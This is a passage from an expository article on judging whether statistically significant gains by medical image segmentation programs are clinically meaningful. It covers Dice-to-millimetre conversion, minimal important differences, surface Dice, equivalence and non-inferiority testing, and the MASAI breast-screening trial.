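| 20 mm | 33.5 cm³ | 0.93 | 0.13 mm | about 670 |
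| 30 mm | 113 cm³ | 0.95 | 0.20 mm | about 2,300 |

An improvement of 0.13 mm adds 0.01 to the Dice score of a 20 mm tumour and 0.04 to that of a 5 mm tumour. An average over tumours of mixed sizes is therefore most sensitive to boundary errors in the small ones.

Some published differences between large and small tumours largely disappear when Dice scores are converted to errors in millimetres. *Quantifying the impact of tumor size and motion on 4DCT‐4DCBCT image registration* examines how well software aligns two kinds of CT scan of a moving tumour. Median Dice scores were about 0.89 to 0.94 for 3 cm tumours and 0.70 to 0.82 for 1 cm tumours, depending on the motion. If those sizes are diameters, the formula gives errors of about 0.6 to 1.1 mm for the large tumours and 0.6 to 1.0 mm for the small ones, so the alignment seems to have been about equally accurate for both.

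The simulation by Häntze and colleagues used a known error of 1 mm, so we can check the formula against it. If each organ is treated as a sphere of the same volume, the formula predicts Dice scores of 0.98 for the liver and 0.96 for the right kidney. The simulation gave 0.97 and 0.94. The formula overestimates the score because a sphere has less surface than any other shape of the same volume, so the same error affects fewer voxels. The right adrenal gland, which is small and thin, scored only 0.72 in the simulation. For an irregular tumour of 33.5 cm³, a Dice gain of 0.01 would therefore correspond to a reduction in boundary error of less than 0.13 mm.

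A mean boundary error in millimetres can hide a large local error, because it averages over the whole surface. The 670 voxels corrected in the 20 mm tumour could all belong to one missed lump about 11 mm across. The mean boundary error also doesn't determine the tumour's volume, which matters when a doctor bases treatment on tumour size. *Segmentation Quality and Volumetric Accuracy in Medical Imaging* (2024) shows that a single contour with a Dice score of 0.90 can understate the volume by up to 18 percent or overstate it by up to 22 percent. At 0.89 the limits are 20 and 25 percent, so the program with the better Dice score can easily have the larger volume error.

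### The number of patients affected

A difference can be given as a number of patients or images instead of in abstract units. In *CaliDent-Net*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to sort dental X-rays into cavities, fillings, implants and impacted teeth. It was right on 96.4 percent of the 191 test images, against 94.1 percent for the best competitor. Miao and colleagues state that this gain of 2.3 percentage points amounts to about four more correct images.

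They also report that the gain is statistically significant, but their test compares accuracy across five training runs on the same 191 images. It shows that the advantage persists when the programs are retrained, but not that it would persist with new patients. Suppose that in a typical run the newer program corrected four of the older one's mistakes and made no new ones, the most favourable split for a net gain of four. Even then, the two-sided p-value would be 0.125, the same as for four heads in four tosses of a fair coin. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation between runs would make it look enormous, because the runs' accuracies had standard deviations of only 0.004 and 0.006.

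Four images are few enough that one would want to look at them. They might show four cavities that a dentist would otherwise have left untreated, or four fillings that the older program had labelled as implants, an error a dentist would notice immediately. Miao and colleagues don't claim a benefit to patients and say that showing one would take prospective clinical studies.

Cuijpers uses psychotherapy to show how much a count of patients can add to a standardised effect size. In a meta-analysis of treatments for depression, the standardised effect was 0.72, which is close to "large". In a related analysis, 41 percent of patients who received psychotherapy responded (their symptoms halved), compared with 17 percent under usual care. The difference of 24 percentage points gives a number needed to treat of about four, meaning that about four patients must have therapy for one extra patient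 to respond. Most patients in therapy did not respond, which a reader could not tell from the label "large".

Turning a continuous score into a count of successes requires a cutoff, and contours have no natural one. If the cutoff is a Dice score of 0.5, a patient whose score rises from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a success, while a rise from 0.52 to 0.85 isn't counted. Cuijpers notes that yes-or-no outcomes also have less statistical power, so a study needs more patients to detect the same improvement.

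### The same average for different patients

Suppose researchers test the two segmentation programs on 50 patients, and the older program does badly on one of them, with a Dice score of 0.30. Here are two ways in which the newer program could raise the average by 0.01:

| | Every patient gains 0.01 | One patient goes from 0.30 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Median gain | 0.01 | 0 |
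| Patients who improve | 50 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0 | 0.071 |
| t | unlimited | 1.0 |
| Newer program's score on the worst patient | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Contours scoring below 0.5, older and newer | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

In the first version the gain is perfectly consistent, so it is as statistically significant as a gain can be. For a 20 mm tumour it moves the contour by 0.13 mm, and the patient whose contour was useless still has a useless one. In the second version p is 0.32, but that patient's score rises from 0.30 to 0.80. If the program's contour lies entirely inside the tumour, it now covers 67 percent of the tumour instead of 18 percent. If anyone's treatment changes in either version, it is probably this patient's.

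If only one patient improves and the others don't change, the t-test can't detect the difference, however large the gain. When one patient out of $n$ gains $g$, the average gain and its standard error are both $g/n$, so t is always 1. With 50 patients, four equal gains would be needed to bring p below 0.05. The Wilcoxon test, which normally discards patients whose scores don't change, would need six.

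I don't think this shows that the test is wrong. One rescue in 50 patients is weak evidence, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10, and the rescue might not happen again if the researchers retrained the program. A doctor would also probably notice and redraw a contour that misses most of a tumour, in which case the newer program saves time without changing the treatment. The p-value is a fair measure of how uncertain the gain is, but it has no bearing on whether the gain is worth following up.

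*MGT–UNet* compares a new program for outlining breast lesions on ultrasound with an older one on 91 images. The new program's average Dice score was 0.035 higher, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.065, which excludes zero. But the differences were far from normally distributed, so the analysis plan called for a Wilcoxon test, which gave p = 0.69. Most likely, scores rose a lot on some images, while the rest split about evenly between small gains and small losses. Whether the new program is useful depends on which images gained, which can't be determined from the average or the p-value.

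### What to report

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends reporting the absolute difference in natural units first, then the relative difference where it helps, and the test result last. This order is also sensible for comparisons of medical imaging methods. For contours, it would mean giving the gain in Dice score and in millimetres, with its interval, before any p-value.

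Papers should report the distribution of the differences along with the average gain. A plot with one point per patient is best, but counts of how many cases improved or worsened also help. Kujur reports that the Dice score improved on 55 of the 80 images and worsened on 25, and that the 95th percentile boundary distance improved on 37, worsened on 15 and stayed the same on 28. Nearly a third of the images had a lower Dice score, despite a p-value of 0.0004.

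Papers should also show the worst cases, because the reason for a failure affects how much it matters. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) tests a general-purpose program on outlining the spleen in CT slices and shows the slices with the lowest scores, three of which were 0. The worst slices had little or no spleen in view, where a few wrong pixels are enough to ruin the score. Scores of 0 on slices through the middle of the organ would be much more worrying.

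The same paper counts a slice as a failure if its Dice score is below 0.5, and compares failures between conditions with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the outcome differs. Suppose that, among the 620 patients of the running example, the older program fails on 12 patients where the newer one succeeds, and the newer one fails on 3 where the older one succeeds. A fair coin tossed 15 times gives a split at least that uneven about 3.5 percent of the time, so p is 0.035. The newer program has nine fewer failures, or one fewer for every 69 patients. The threshold for failure is somewhat arbitrary, so researchers should choose it before they see the scores, preferably after asking the doctors who will use the contours at what point they would discard one and start again.

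## Clinical significance: the smallest difference that would change care

To tell whether a Dice gain of 0.01 or a boundary shift of 0.13 mm would change anyone's treatment, someone first has to work out the smallest difference that would lead a doctor to act differently.

Mendrik and Aylward (2021), in *A Framework for Challenge Design*, discuss this problem for challenges, competitions in which teams run their programs on the same medical images. They say a difference has practical significance if it is useful for making a decision, which depends on the effect size as well as the p-value. Doctors usually call this clinical significance, a term Mendrik and Aylward find clearer because a small but statistically significant difference between two methods may have no effect on treatment or outcome. In their example, one program outlines tumours slightly better than another. Radiotherapists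 irradiate some extra tissue around a tumour to allow for unseen spread and for errors, and the improvement may be real but too small to let them irradiate less tissue.

### A definition made for questionnaires

Clinical researchers ran into the same problem in the late 1980s, when they began to measure quality of life in chronic lung disease with questionnaires. Doctors could not tell what a change of a few points meant. In 1989 Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt proposed the minimal clinically important difference. They defined it as the smallest difference in score "which patients perceive as beneficial" and which would require a change in the patient's management, as long as side effects and cost are not excessive (quoted in Houchen-Wolloff and Evans, *Unravelling the mystery of the 'minimum important difference' using practical outcome measures*, 2019).

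This definition requires that the patient notice the difference and that the care change. Later writers have often dropped the requirement about care. *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments* cites a 2022 review of 95 articles that defined the term, 65 of which left out the words on side effects, cost and management.

For contours, the useful part of the definition is the one about care. Patients never see the outline of their tumour and can't perceive a difference in Dice score. At most they feel the consequences months later, such as a dry mouth because the beam hit a salivary gland, and they can't trace these back to a contour. A newer version of the definition, by Schünemann, also accepts the judgement of "informed proxies", who can be doctors. That helps a little, since a doctor can say whether a contour needs correcting, but Houchen-Wolloff and Evans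 point out that a proxy may be unable to rate what only the patient experiences.

The smallest important difference between two contouring methods is the smallest one that would change care, for example by altering the radiation plan, the extent of an operation or the decision to stop a drug. It also makes sense to count a difference that gets the patient treated sooner.

### Why a significant gain may change no treatment

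With this definition, the case against treating a p-value as evidence of clinical benefit has four steps:

1. A significance test asks whether the true difference is zero.
2. With enough images, any true difference becomes statistically significant.
3. Treatment changes in steps, or larger errors elsewhere limit its precision.
4. So a statistically significant gain may change no treatment.

Most papers use the t-test and the Wilcoxon test to check whether a gain differs from zero, but researchers could instead test whether it exceeds some other value. Zero is popular partly because choosing it requires no medical knowledge.

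With enough images, nearly every comparison will produce a significant difference, because t grows with the number of images and two differently designed programs almost never have exactly the same average. Very few images can be enough if the two methods behave almost identically. *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) compares a new method with the strongest existing one on images from unfamiliar sources. In one of its four comparisons, the new method's Dice score on prostate scans was 0.0014 higher, with a p-value of 0.033 from only 22 cases. On a structure with a radius of 20 mm, that gain is equivalent to moving the boundary by about a fiftieth of a millimetre. If the test was a paired t-test, the differences between the two methods varied by only about 0.003 from case to case, compared with 0.06 in the running example.

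Most published comparisons have the opposite problem and are too small to show that even a gain of 0.01 is real. More images also help less when the data are flawed. Mendrik and Aylward simulated two groups of patients who differ on a single measurement, and a classifier that tells them apart with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. With clean data, 200 cases were enough to detect a difference of 0.04 between two classifiers. Detecting it took about 500 cases when 2 percent of the training cases had the wrong label, and more than 700 with 2 percent noise in the data. They add that large image collections have biases, so a significant difference in one collection may not exist in a hospital.

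The third step, a medical claim about how treatment responds, isn't always true. Some treatment decisions are unaffected by a small gain. If a radiotherapy department uses the same treatment margin for every patient with a given tumour, and sets it in whole millimetres, then contours that are 0.13 mm better won't change it. Other decisions are made for one patient at a time, as when a doctor stops a drug because a tumour has grown past a cut-off. A slightly different measurement then makes no difference to most patients but reverses the decision for the few who are close to the cut-off. If it does so for one patient in 200, the average effect is small, but that patient gets a different treatment.

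Radiation dose varies smoothly across the body, so a small shift in a contour usually produces a small shift in dose. The question is whether anyone would notice the effect.

Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy*, tested a program from the AI company DeepMind that outlines 21 organs at risk on CT scans. It did clearly worse than human radiographers on the right lens of the eye. Nikolov and colleagues considered this less worrying than it looks, because patients are unlikely to look in the same direction during treatment as during the planning scan, so the lens will probably have moved. *Beyond the LUMIR challenge* (2025), on software that aligns one scan with another, similarly argues that if two methods' errors are both much smaller than a voxel, a statistically significant difference between them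 may have little practical relevance.

Reader variation is often the largest of these errors. If two experts' contours of a tumour with a 20 mm radius differ by 1 mm on average, the Dice score between the contours is about 0.925, by the same conversion as before. The newer program's gain of 0.01, or 0.13 mm, is about an eighth of the difference between the experts.

Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023) argue in *Approaching Peak Ground Truth* that beyond some point a higher score no longer means better performance in the real world, because a program that matched the reference contour perfectly would also reproduce the expert's mistakes. They expect this point to lie somewhere between how closely different experts agree and how closely one expert agrees with their own earlier work.

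Two readers agreed at 0.92 on the brain tumours in ReMIND that take up contrast dye. Programs that score 0.89 and 0.90 are below that, so the gain could be a real improvement. The readers agreed at only 0.86 on the tumours that don't take up dye, so there the same gain may mean only that the newer program is better at imitating whoever drew the reference. Reader agreement is a rough guide, since a reference that several experts agree on has fewer random errors and leaves more room for improvement. Kofler and colleagues also warn that if all the experts make the same mistake, their agreement will be misleadingly high.

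A statistically significant gain may or may not change treatment, and a p-value can't show whether it is clinically useful. Its usefulness depends on the particular treatment and on how precise the rest of that treatment is.

### Objections

One objection is that small gains add up. Ten real gains of 0.01 would raise a program's score from 0.80 to 0.90. On a 20 mm tumour that is a difference of 1.3 mm, which a radiotherapist might well be able to use. Dismissing each gain separately would miss this improvement.

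This is a good objection when the gains are real, but gains can also come from selection. Suppose a team tests five variants of a program on 62 patients and publishes the one that scores highest, though none is better than the original. If the standard error is 0.0076, as in the running example, and chance affects each variant independently, the best of the five will beat the original by about 0.009 on average. That is close to the median gain that Christodoulou and colleagues found in published papers. Ten such papers would report a total gain of nearly 0.09 without any real progress. A fairer way to credit accumulated gains is to compare the newest program directly with whatever hospitals use now, on new patients.

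A tiny effect can still matter if enough people receive it. Houchen-Wolloff and Evans give the standard example of blood pressure, where lowering a population's average systolic pressure by 2 mmHg can prevent a substantial number of strokes, although it makes almost no difference to one person's risk. This argument works for blood pressure because researchers have measured how the risk of stroke rises with it, but nobody has a comparable curve relating Dice scores to cancer recurrence.

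A trial couldn't detect a very small benefit from better contours. Suppose they prevented one recurrence in every 10,000 patients, or 100 in a million. If about 10 percent of patients have a recurrence, a trial would need roughly 140 million patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The case for better contours would have to rest on separate evidence that they improve the dose and that the improved dose reduces recurrence.

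The objection does show that the smallest important difference depends on cost, as the 1989 definition already allowed. A very small benefit might be enough if a hospital can switch programs with a free update, but probably not if switching takes months of checking the new program and retraining staff.

Thresholds are conventions. The smallest important difference on the six-minute walk test, which measures how far a patient can walk in that time, was originally put at 54 metres, but a later systematic review put it between 14 and 30.5 metres. For Dice scores, 0.70 is a popular mark of good overlap, but *AdaSwitch3D*, a study of breast tumour outlines on MRI, notes that it was not developed as a clinically validated threshold.

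However, zero is also a conventional threshold, and it has less to do with patients than any of these thresholds. Doctors can at least dispute a threshold that comes with a stated reason. A gain just above such a threshold is not completely different from one just below it, and reporting the confidence interval lets readers apply their own threshold.

Finally, a program may save time without being more accurate, and this can be a large benefit. In head and neck cancer, an expert can spend four hours or more outlining the organs for one patient, and longer delays before treatment are associated with higher rates of recurrence and death. A Dice score is a poor measure of time saved, so a team that claims this benefit should measure the time directly.

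### Ways to set a smallest important difference

People who design clinical trials have to decide what difference they want to detect before they recruit anyone, because it determines how many patients they need. Halving the difference quadruples the number of patients. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018), in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, recommend a difference that matters to at least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients, doctors or funders. They observe that trial teams often seem to choose based on convenience or budget.

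A team that compares segmentation programs on stored scans has an incentive to set a low threshold for clinical significance, because doing so makes the improvement it reports look important and has no downside for the team.

**Anchoring to a decision or an outcome.** Cook and colleagues favour methods that tie the difference to something people already understand. For image analysis, Mendrik and Aylward suggest "scoring-guide scales", which translate the size of an error into its clinical effect. Researchers then compare how many patients each method puts at each point on the scale. Here is an invented scale for the two segmentation programs:

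| Largest boundary error | Chance of recurrence | Older program, patients per 100 | Newer program, patients per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 mm | 10% | 80 | 82 |
| 3 to 6 mm | 15% | 15 | 14 |
| Over 6 mm | 30% | 5 | 4 |

The expected recurrence rate is 11.75 percent with the older program and 11.5 percent with the newer one, which is one fewer recurrence for every 400 patients. A hospital can weigh that against the cost of switching, which it can't do with a Dice score.

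The second column is the hard one to fill in. Mendrik and Aylward suggest getting its values from past patients' records or from experts. But tumours that are hard to outline are probably also hard to treat, so the records could easily make a bad contour look more harmful than it is.

Some teams use a doctor's decision as the anchor instead. *Validation of different automated segmentation models for target volume contouring*, a study of radiotherapy after breast cancer surgery, graded contours from "no adjustments" to "not usable", then used an ROC analysis to find the Dice scores and distances that best predicted a contour needing no corrections or only minor ones. Grading contours is much easier than waiting for recurrences, but a doctor's wish to correct a contour doesn't prove that the patient would have been worse off without the correction.

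The result also depends on how much improvement on the anchor counts as important. *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* describes some studies that counted patients as importantly better if they felt "a little" better and others that required at least moderate improvement, which led to different thresholds.

Mendrik and Aylward also suggest comparing a program with "meaningful reference groups". Researchers score novices, intermediate readers and experts on the same images and report which group the program resembles. A statement like "this program performs at the level of an expert" is easy to understand.

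What it means for a program to match human readers depends on who the readers were. *Automated segmentation of pediatric neuroblastoma on multi-modal MRI* (2025) reports a median Dice score of 0.77 (range 0.47 to 0.92) between human readers of a childhood tumour. The readers were students, so a program that matched them would not necessarily match a specialist. Even specialists may agree poorly because the task is hard, which makes their agreement an easy standard to meet. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* cites an average agreement of 0.84 for the parotid, the largest salivary gland, and describes such figures as context rather than a clinical threshold.

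Limits borrowed from other settings may also not suit the task. *Deep Learning-Based CT Segmentation of a Non-radiopaque Hydrogel Rectal Spacer* concerns a gel that doctors inject to push the rectum away from the prostate before radiotherapy. The study followed good practice by fixing its limits in advance, a Dice score of at least 0.75 and a mean distance of at most 2 mm. But it based them on reader variation for other pelvic structures and on benchmarks for commercial software. The gel is invisible on CT, so there is little reason to think the same limits apply.

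A common rule in medicine sets the smallest important difference at half a standard deviation, without using outcomes or expert opinion. With the earlier figures for nnU-Net, it would give a Dice difference of 0.015 for the hippocampus and 0.06 for the swelling around brain tumours. Neither value is based on treatment. Cook and colleagues say that trial designers should not use methods of this kind.

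The spread is still useful for judging individual patients. In a shuttle walking test, where patients walk at a steadily rising pace, Houchen-Wolloff and Evans found that one person's distance could vary by about 55 metres between two attempts with no change in health. The smallest important differences for people with COPD, a chronic lung disease, are 35.5 and 47.5 metres. A group that improves by 50 metres on average has probably benefited, but a single patient could improve that much with no change in health. Borel, Provencher and colleagues (2013), in *Responsiveness of Various Exercise-Testing Protocols to Therapeutic Interventions in COPD*, therefore warn against using group thresholds to sort individuals into responders and non-responders.

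Cook and colleagues also favour expert panels, surveys and interviews, which are quick and can include patients. But doctors don't think in Dice scores, so their opinion about whether a difference of 0.01 matters is unlikely to be useful. It would be better to show them pairs of contours and ask whether they would plan the treatment differently. The people who built the program should not be among those asked.

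These approaches can give quite different answers, so Borel and colleagues recommend combining them and having more confidence where they agree. For contours, this might mean asking a doctor when a correction is needed and checking that judgement against the effect on radiation dose.

### Surface Dice: a threshold inside the score

Nikolov and colleagues built a threshold into the score. They reasoned that a doctor will check every contour, so the useful quantity is the share of the surface the doctor would have to redraw. The ordinary Dice score measures this poorly, because a thin error around the whole contour, which must all be redrawn, can score the same as a larger error in one place that needs a single edit.

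Their measure, surface Dice, compares the two surfaces instead of the two volumes and ignores any error smaller than a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\text{Surface Dice} = \frac{|S_1 \text{ within } \tau \text{ of } S_2| + |S_2 \text{ within } \tau \text{ of } S_1|}{|S_1| + |S_2|}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two surfaces, and the vertical bars stand for area. A score of 0.95 means about 95 percent of the surface is close enough to need no correction. Nikolov and colleagues set the tolerance for each organ at the 95th percentile of the distances between different oncologists' contours on seven scans. On those scans, the oncologists would therefore score about 0.95 against one another.

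Surface Dice can rank contours very differently. These are average scores on 24 CT scans from other hospitals:

| Organ | Program, Dice | Program, surface Dice | Radiographers, surface Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.962 |
| Left optic nerve | 0.781 | 0.976 | 0.960 |
| Brainstem | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.967 |

The program has similar Dice scores on the optic nerve and the brainstem, but a doctor would have to redraw about a sixth of the brainstem's surface, while nearly all of the optic nerve's surface is within tolerance. The optic nerve's Dice score is low mainly because the nerve is so thin.

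In the running example, suppose the tolerance is 2 mm. If each program's error were the same all over a 20 mm tumour, 1.47 mm for the older program and 1.33 mm for the newer one, both would have a surface Dice of 1 and the measure would show no gain. Real errors vary from place to place. If they follow a bell curve centred on the expert's boundary, with those averages, about 72 percent of the older program's surface is within tolerance and 77 percent of the newer one's. Even if this gain makes no difference to the radiation plan, it could spare the doctor some redrawing.

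A built-in threshold still needs to be justified. A tolerance based on reader variation accepts errors no bigger than the differences between experts, but experts can disagree by enough to harm a patient. Such a tolerance also comes from the spread of the data, a basis for thresholds that Cook and colleagues reject for trials. Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge that wide variation between oncologists could make the tolerance too generous to the program. They also treat any gap of less than 5 percentage points between program and radiographers as unimportant. In the journal version, *Clinically Applicable Segmentation of Head and Neck Anatomy for Radiotherapy* (2021), they say there is no consensus on how much variation is negligible.

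Surface Dice also ignores where an error lies and how far it extends beyond the tolerance. Fazekas, Budai and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically informed automated evaluation pipeline for medical image segmentation*, show a prostate contour that spilled into the bladder on one MRI slice. They call it unacceptable, yet it had a Dice score of 0.94 and a surface Dice of 0.89 with a 3 mm tolerance. Their own measure, the Medical Similarity Index, lets the user penalize errors outside the organ more heavily than errors inside it, or the reverse. With a weight of 10 on outside errors, the contour scored 0.40. The user has to choose the weights, and one contour of fibroids (benign growths in the womb) scored from 0.39 to 0.86 depending on that choice.

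## Testing against a margin: superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Researchers can build a smallest important difference into the test by fixing a statistical margin before they see any results. The margin is a difference that the new method has to exceed or that the data have to rule out. The t-test in the running example had no margin and only checked whether the true gain could be zero.

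Smiley, Glazier and Shoda (2023), in *Null regions*, show that tests with and without a statistical margin follow the same procedure. The researcher marks out a null region, the range of true differences that the test is supposed to rule out, and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies outside it. If M is the statistical margin and a positive difference favours the new method, there are four possible claims:

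| Claim about the new method | Null region | Where the whole interval must lie |
|---|---|---|
| Superior to zero | 0 and below | Above 0 |
| Superior by a margin | +M and below | Above +M |
| Non-inferior | −M and below | Above −M |
| Equivalent | −M and below, +M and above | Between −M and +M |

An ordinary significant result shows superiority to zero. Superiority by a margin means the gain is also large enough to matter. Non-inferiority means the new method is at most slightly worse, which can be enough if it has another advantage. Smiley and colleagues give the example of a cancer treatment with fewer side effects. Equivalence means that any difference, in either direction, is too small to matter.

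Suppose radiotherapists agree in advance that a difference of less than 0.02 in mean Dice score wouldn't change their treatment. (The figure is invented. On a tumour with a radius of 20 mm it corresponds to moving the boundary by 0.27 mm.) Here are five results that a comparison of the two programs might give:

| 95% interval for the gain | Superior to zero | Superior by 0.02 | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
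|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 to 0.038 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.005 to 0.015 (the example with 620 patients) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.005 to 0.025 (the example with 62 patients) | No | No | Yes | No |
| −0.016 to −0.004 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.030 to 0.040 | No | No | No | No |

With 620 patients, the newer program is both significantly better than the older one and equivalent to it, because the gain is real but too small to affect treatment. In the fourth row, the newer program is significantly worse, but a hospital could reasonably choose it if it saved enough time.

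The verdict depends on the margin. Before rounding, the interval for 620 patients runs from 0.0053 to 0.0147. If the researchers had picked a margin of 0.005, the minimum gain that Gao and colleagues used for Camyla, the newer program would be superior by that margin. With a margin of 0.02, the same data would show equivalence. A team that picks the margin after seeing the interval can therefore usually get the verdict it wants.

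Testing against a margin also prevents a large sample alone from establishing superiority. Smiley and colleagues point out that if the observed gain is smaller than the margin M, researchers cannot establish that the new method is superior by M, however many patients they include.

### The two one-sided tests

Researchers usually test for equivalence with two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range:

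$$t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{\bar{d} + M}{SE} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{M - \bar{d}}{SE}$$

A large $t_{\text{lower}}$ is evidence that the new method isn't worse by M or more, so this test alone is a non-inferiority test. A large $t_{\text{upper}}$ is evidence that the new method isn't better by M or more. Both must be significant to show equivalence, so the p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two.

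With 62 patients the standard error is 0.0076, which gives $t_{\text{lower}}$ = 3.9 (p below 0.001) and $t_{\text{upper}}$ = 1.3 (p about 0.10). The newer program is non-inferior, but a gain of 0.02 or more remains possible, so the researchers can't claim equivalence. With 620 patients, the t statistics are 12.4 and 4.15, and both tests are highly significant.

Each of the two tests usually uses a 5% threshold, which is equivalent to requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie between −M and +M. The 95% interval is slightly wider, so using it is stricter. Both intervals give the same verdicts in the table.

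### A non-significant difference is not equality

In the last row of the table, the test against zero shows no significant difference, but the comparison produced too little information to rule out the newer program being 0.03 worse or 0.04 better. Patra and Jha say that anyone who wants to claim an effect is negligible must first decide what size of effect is too small to matter and then run an equivalence test.

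A liver ultrasound study by Kuroda, Oguri and colleagues (2026), *WFUMB-Recommended Versus Manufacturer-Optimized Protocols*, follows this rule by not making the claim. Fat in the liver weakens an ultrasound beam, so a scanner can estimate fat content from how quickly the beam fades. The study compared two protocols for where in the liver to take this measurement, one from the scanner's manufacturer and one from an international ultrasound federation. Neither protocol involves AI, but comparing two AI programs raises the same problem. MRI provided the reference for all 565 patients.

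For detecting any excess fat, both rules had an AUC of 0.92 (p = 0.23). The AUCs for more severe grades didn't differ significantly either. On the Obuchowski index, which extends the AUC to several grades of disease, the manufacturer's rule scored 0.92 and the federation's 0.91 (p = 0.04). Someone going only by p-values would conclude that the rules are equal on AUC and different on the Obuchowski index, though the gaps are about 0.01 or less on both.

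Kuroda and colleagues draw neither conclusion. They think a gap of 0.01 is unlikely to change any patient's grade. Because they set no equivalence margin in advance, they claim only that their data do not demonstrate an advantage for either rule, not that the rules are interchangeable. They add that a difference too small to matter for one patient could still be systematic across a population.

Their caution seems justified, since the results varied between hospitals. At the largest, the manufacturer's rule had a significantly higher AUC for any excess fat (0.92 against 0.90), while at the smallest the federation's rule agreed better with MRI. Setting a margin now wouldn't help much, because the overall gaps are already known to be around 0.01, and a generous margin such as 0.05 would almost certainly produce "equivalence".

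### Letting the data choose the bounds

Zhang, Hides and colleagues (2025) tested for equivalence in *nnSAM2*. Their program outlines the muscles beside the lower spine on MRI and CT after being given one outlined slice from each of six datasets. They compared the muscle volume, fat content and CT density calculated from its contours with those from manual contours, and reported that the two sets of values were statistically equivalent (p < 0.05).

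That claim depends on the bounds. Zhang and colleagues mention predefined bounds when describing the tests but don't give their values. For each measurement, they report the smallest bound at which the test would have passed, as a percentage of the manual value. It ranges from 0.34 percent for muscle volume on one set of MRI scans to 13.25 percent for muscle volume on one set of CT scans. They call this figure more objective and reproducible than a tolerance set by experts.

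It is reproducible, but it can't support a claim of equivalence, because every comparison passes if the bound is wide enough. On the CT scans with the 13.25 percent figure, the program's volumes were on average 12.7 mL too large, against a manual average of 101 mL. The average absolute error was also 12.7 mL, so the program must have overestimated the muscle in nearly all 100 patients. Calling that equivalent would mean accepting an error of an eighth of the muscle's volume.

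The smallest passing bound is still useful as a description, because it gives a limit for the program's average error that a doctor can compare with the error that is tolerable for the purpose. A constant overestimate might not matter for tracking one patient's muscle over time, since it would largely cancel out between scans, but it would matter if the doctor compared the volume with a fixed normal range.

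These tests also compare only averages. On one MRI dataset, the program's mean volume for the right-hand muscles was within 1 mL of the manual mean, but its typical error for a single patient was about 6 mL. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean, so two methods can be equivalent on average and still give different results for individual patients.

### Significant trials and their own important differences

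Clinical trials show what happens when researchers name an important difference, as they do when planning a trial's size, but don't test against it. In *Can testing clinical significance reduce false positive rates in randomized controlled trials?*, Bigirumurame and Kasim (2017) collected 50 trials with statistically significant results from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, and checked where each confidence interval lay relative to the difference that trial had named as important.

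| Position of the 95% interval | Trials |
|---|---|
| Entirely beyond the important difference | 10 (20%) |
| Entirely short of it | 3 (6%) |
| Includes it | 37 (74%) |

All 50 treatments differed significantly from their comparators, but only ten trials showed that the effect was at least as large as the difference the team had specified as important. None of the papers used that difference to interpret the result. The sample is small and not systematic, and some teams may have chosen the difference to fit a budget, a practice that Cook and colleagues describe.

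An interval that includes the important difference is compatible with an effect of exactly that size, so it doesn't follow that the pattern partly explains why so many published findings are false positives, as Bigirumurame and Kasim suggest it may. Most trials are also too small for the whole interval to lie beyond the important difference. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference δ has a standard error of about δ/2.8, so the whole interval lies beyond δ only if the observed difference is at least δ + 1.96 × δ/2.8, or 1.7δ.

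Testing for superiority by a margin therefore requires a large trial. If a treatment's true effect is 1.5δ, showing that it exceeds δ takes four times as many patients as a standard trial designed to detect δ, because the difference to be detected is only 0.5δ. Showing non-inferiority can take just as many patients. For example, a trial of AI in breast screening was very large.

### The MASAI trial

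In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. They find more cancers than one would, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely take over part of this work.

Software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, about 92 percent of the total, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more. A radiologist always made the final decision. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

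MASAI was a non-inferiority trial whose main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The statistical margin was 20 percent, so the AI group's rate could be at most 1.2 times the other group's.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The table below adds the number of cancers found at screening, from a summary of the trial in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). It also adds the number of readings, from an interim analysis in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023).

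| | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18), p = 0.41 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51), p = 0.002 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |
| Readings, first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 | 44% fewer |

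A ratio of 1 means no difference. The confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates ends at 1.18, below the non-inferiority margin of 1.2, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show a reduction. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more.

### "12 percent fewer"

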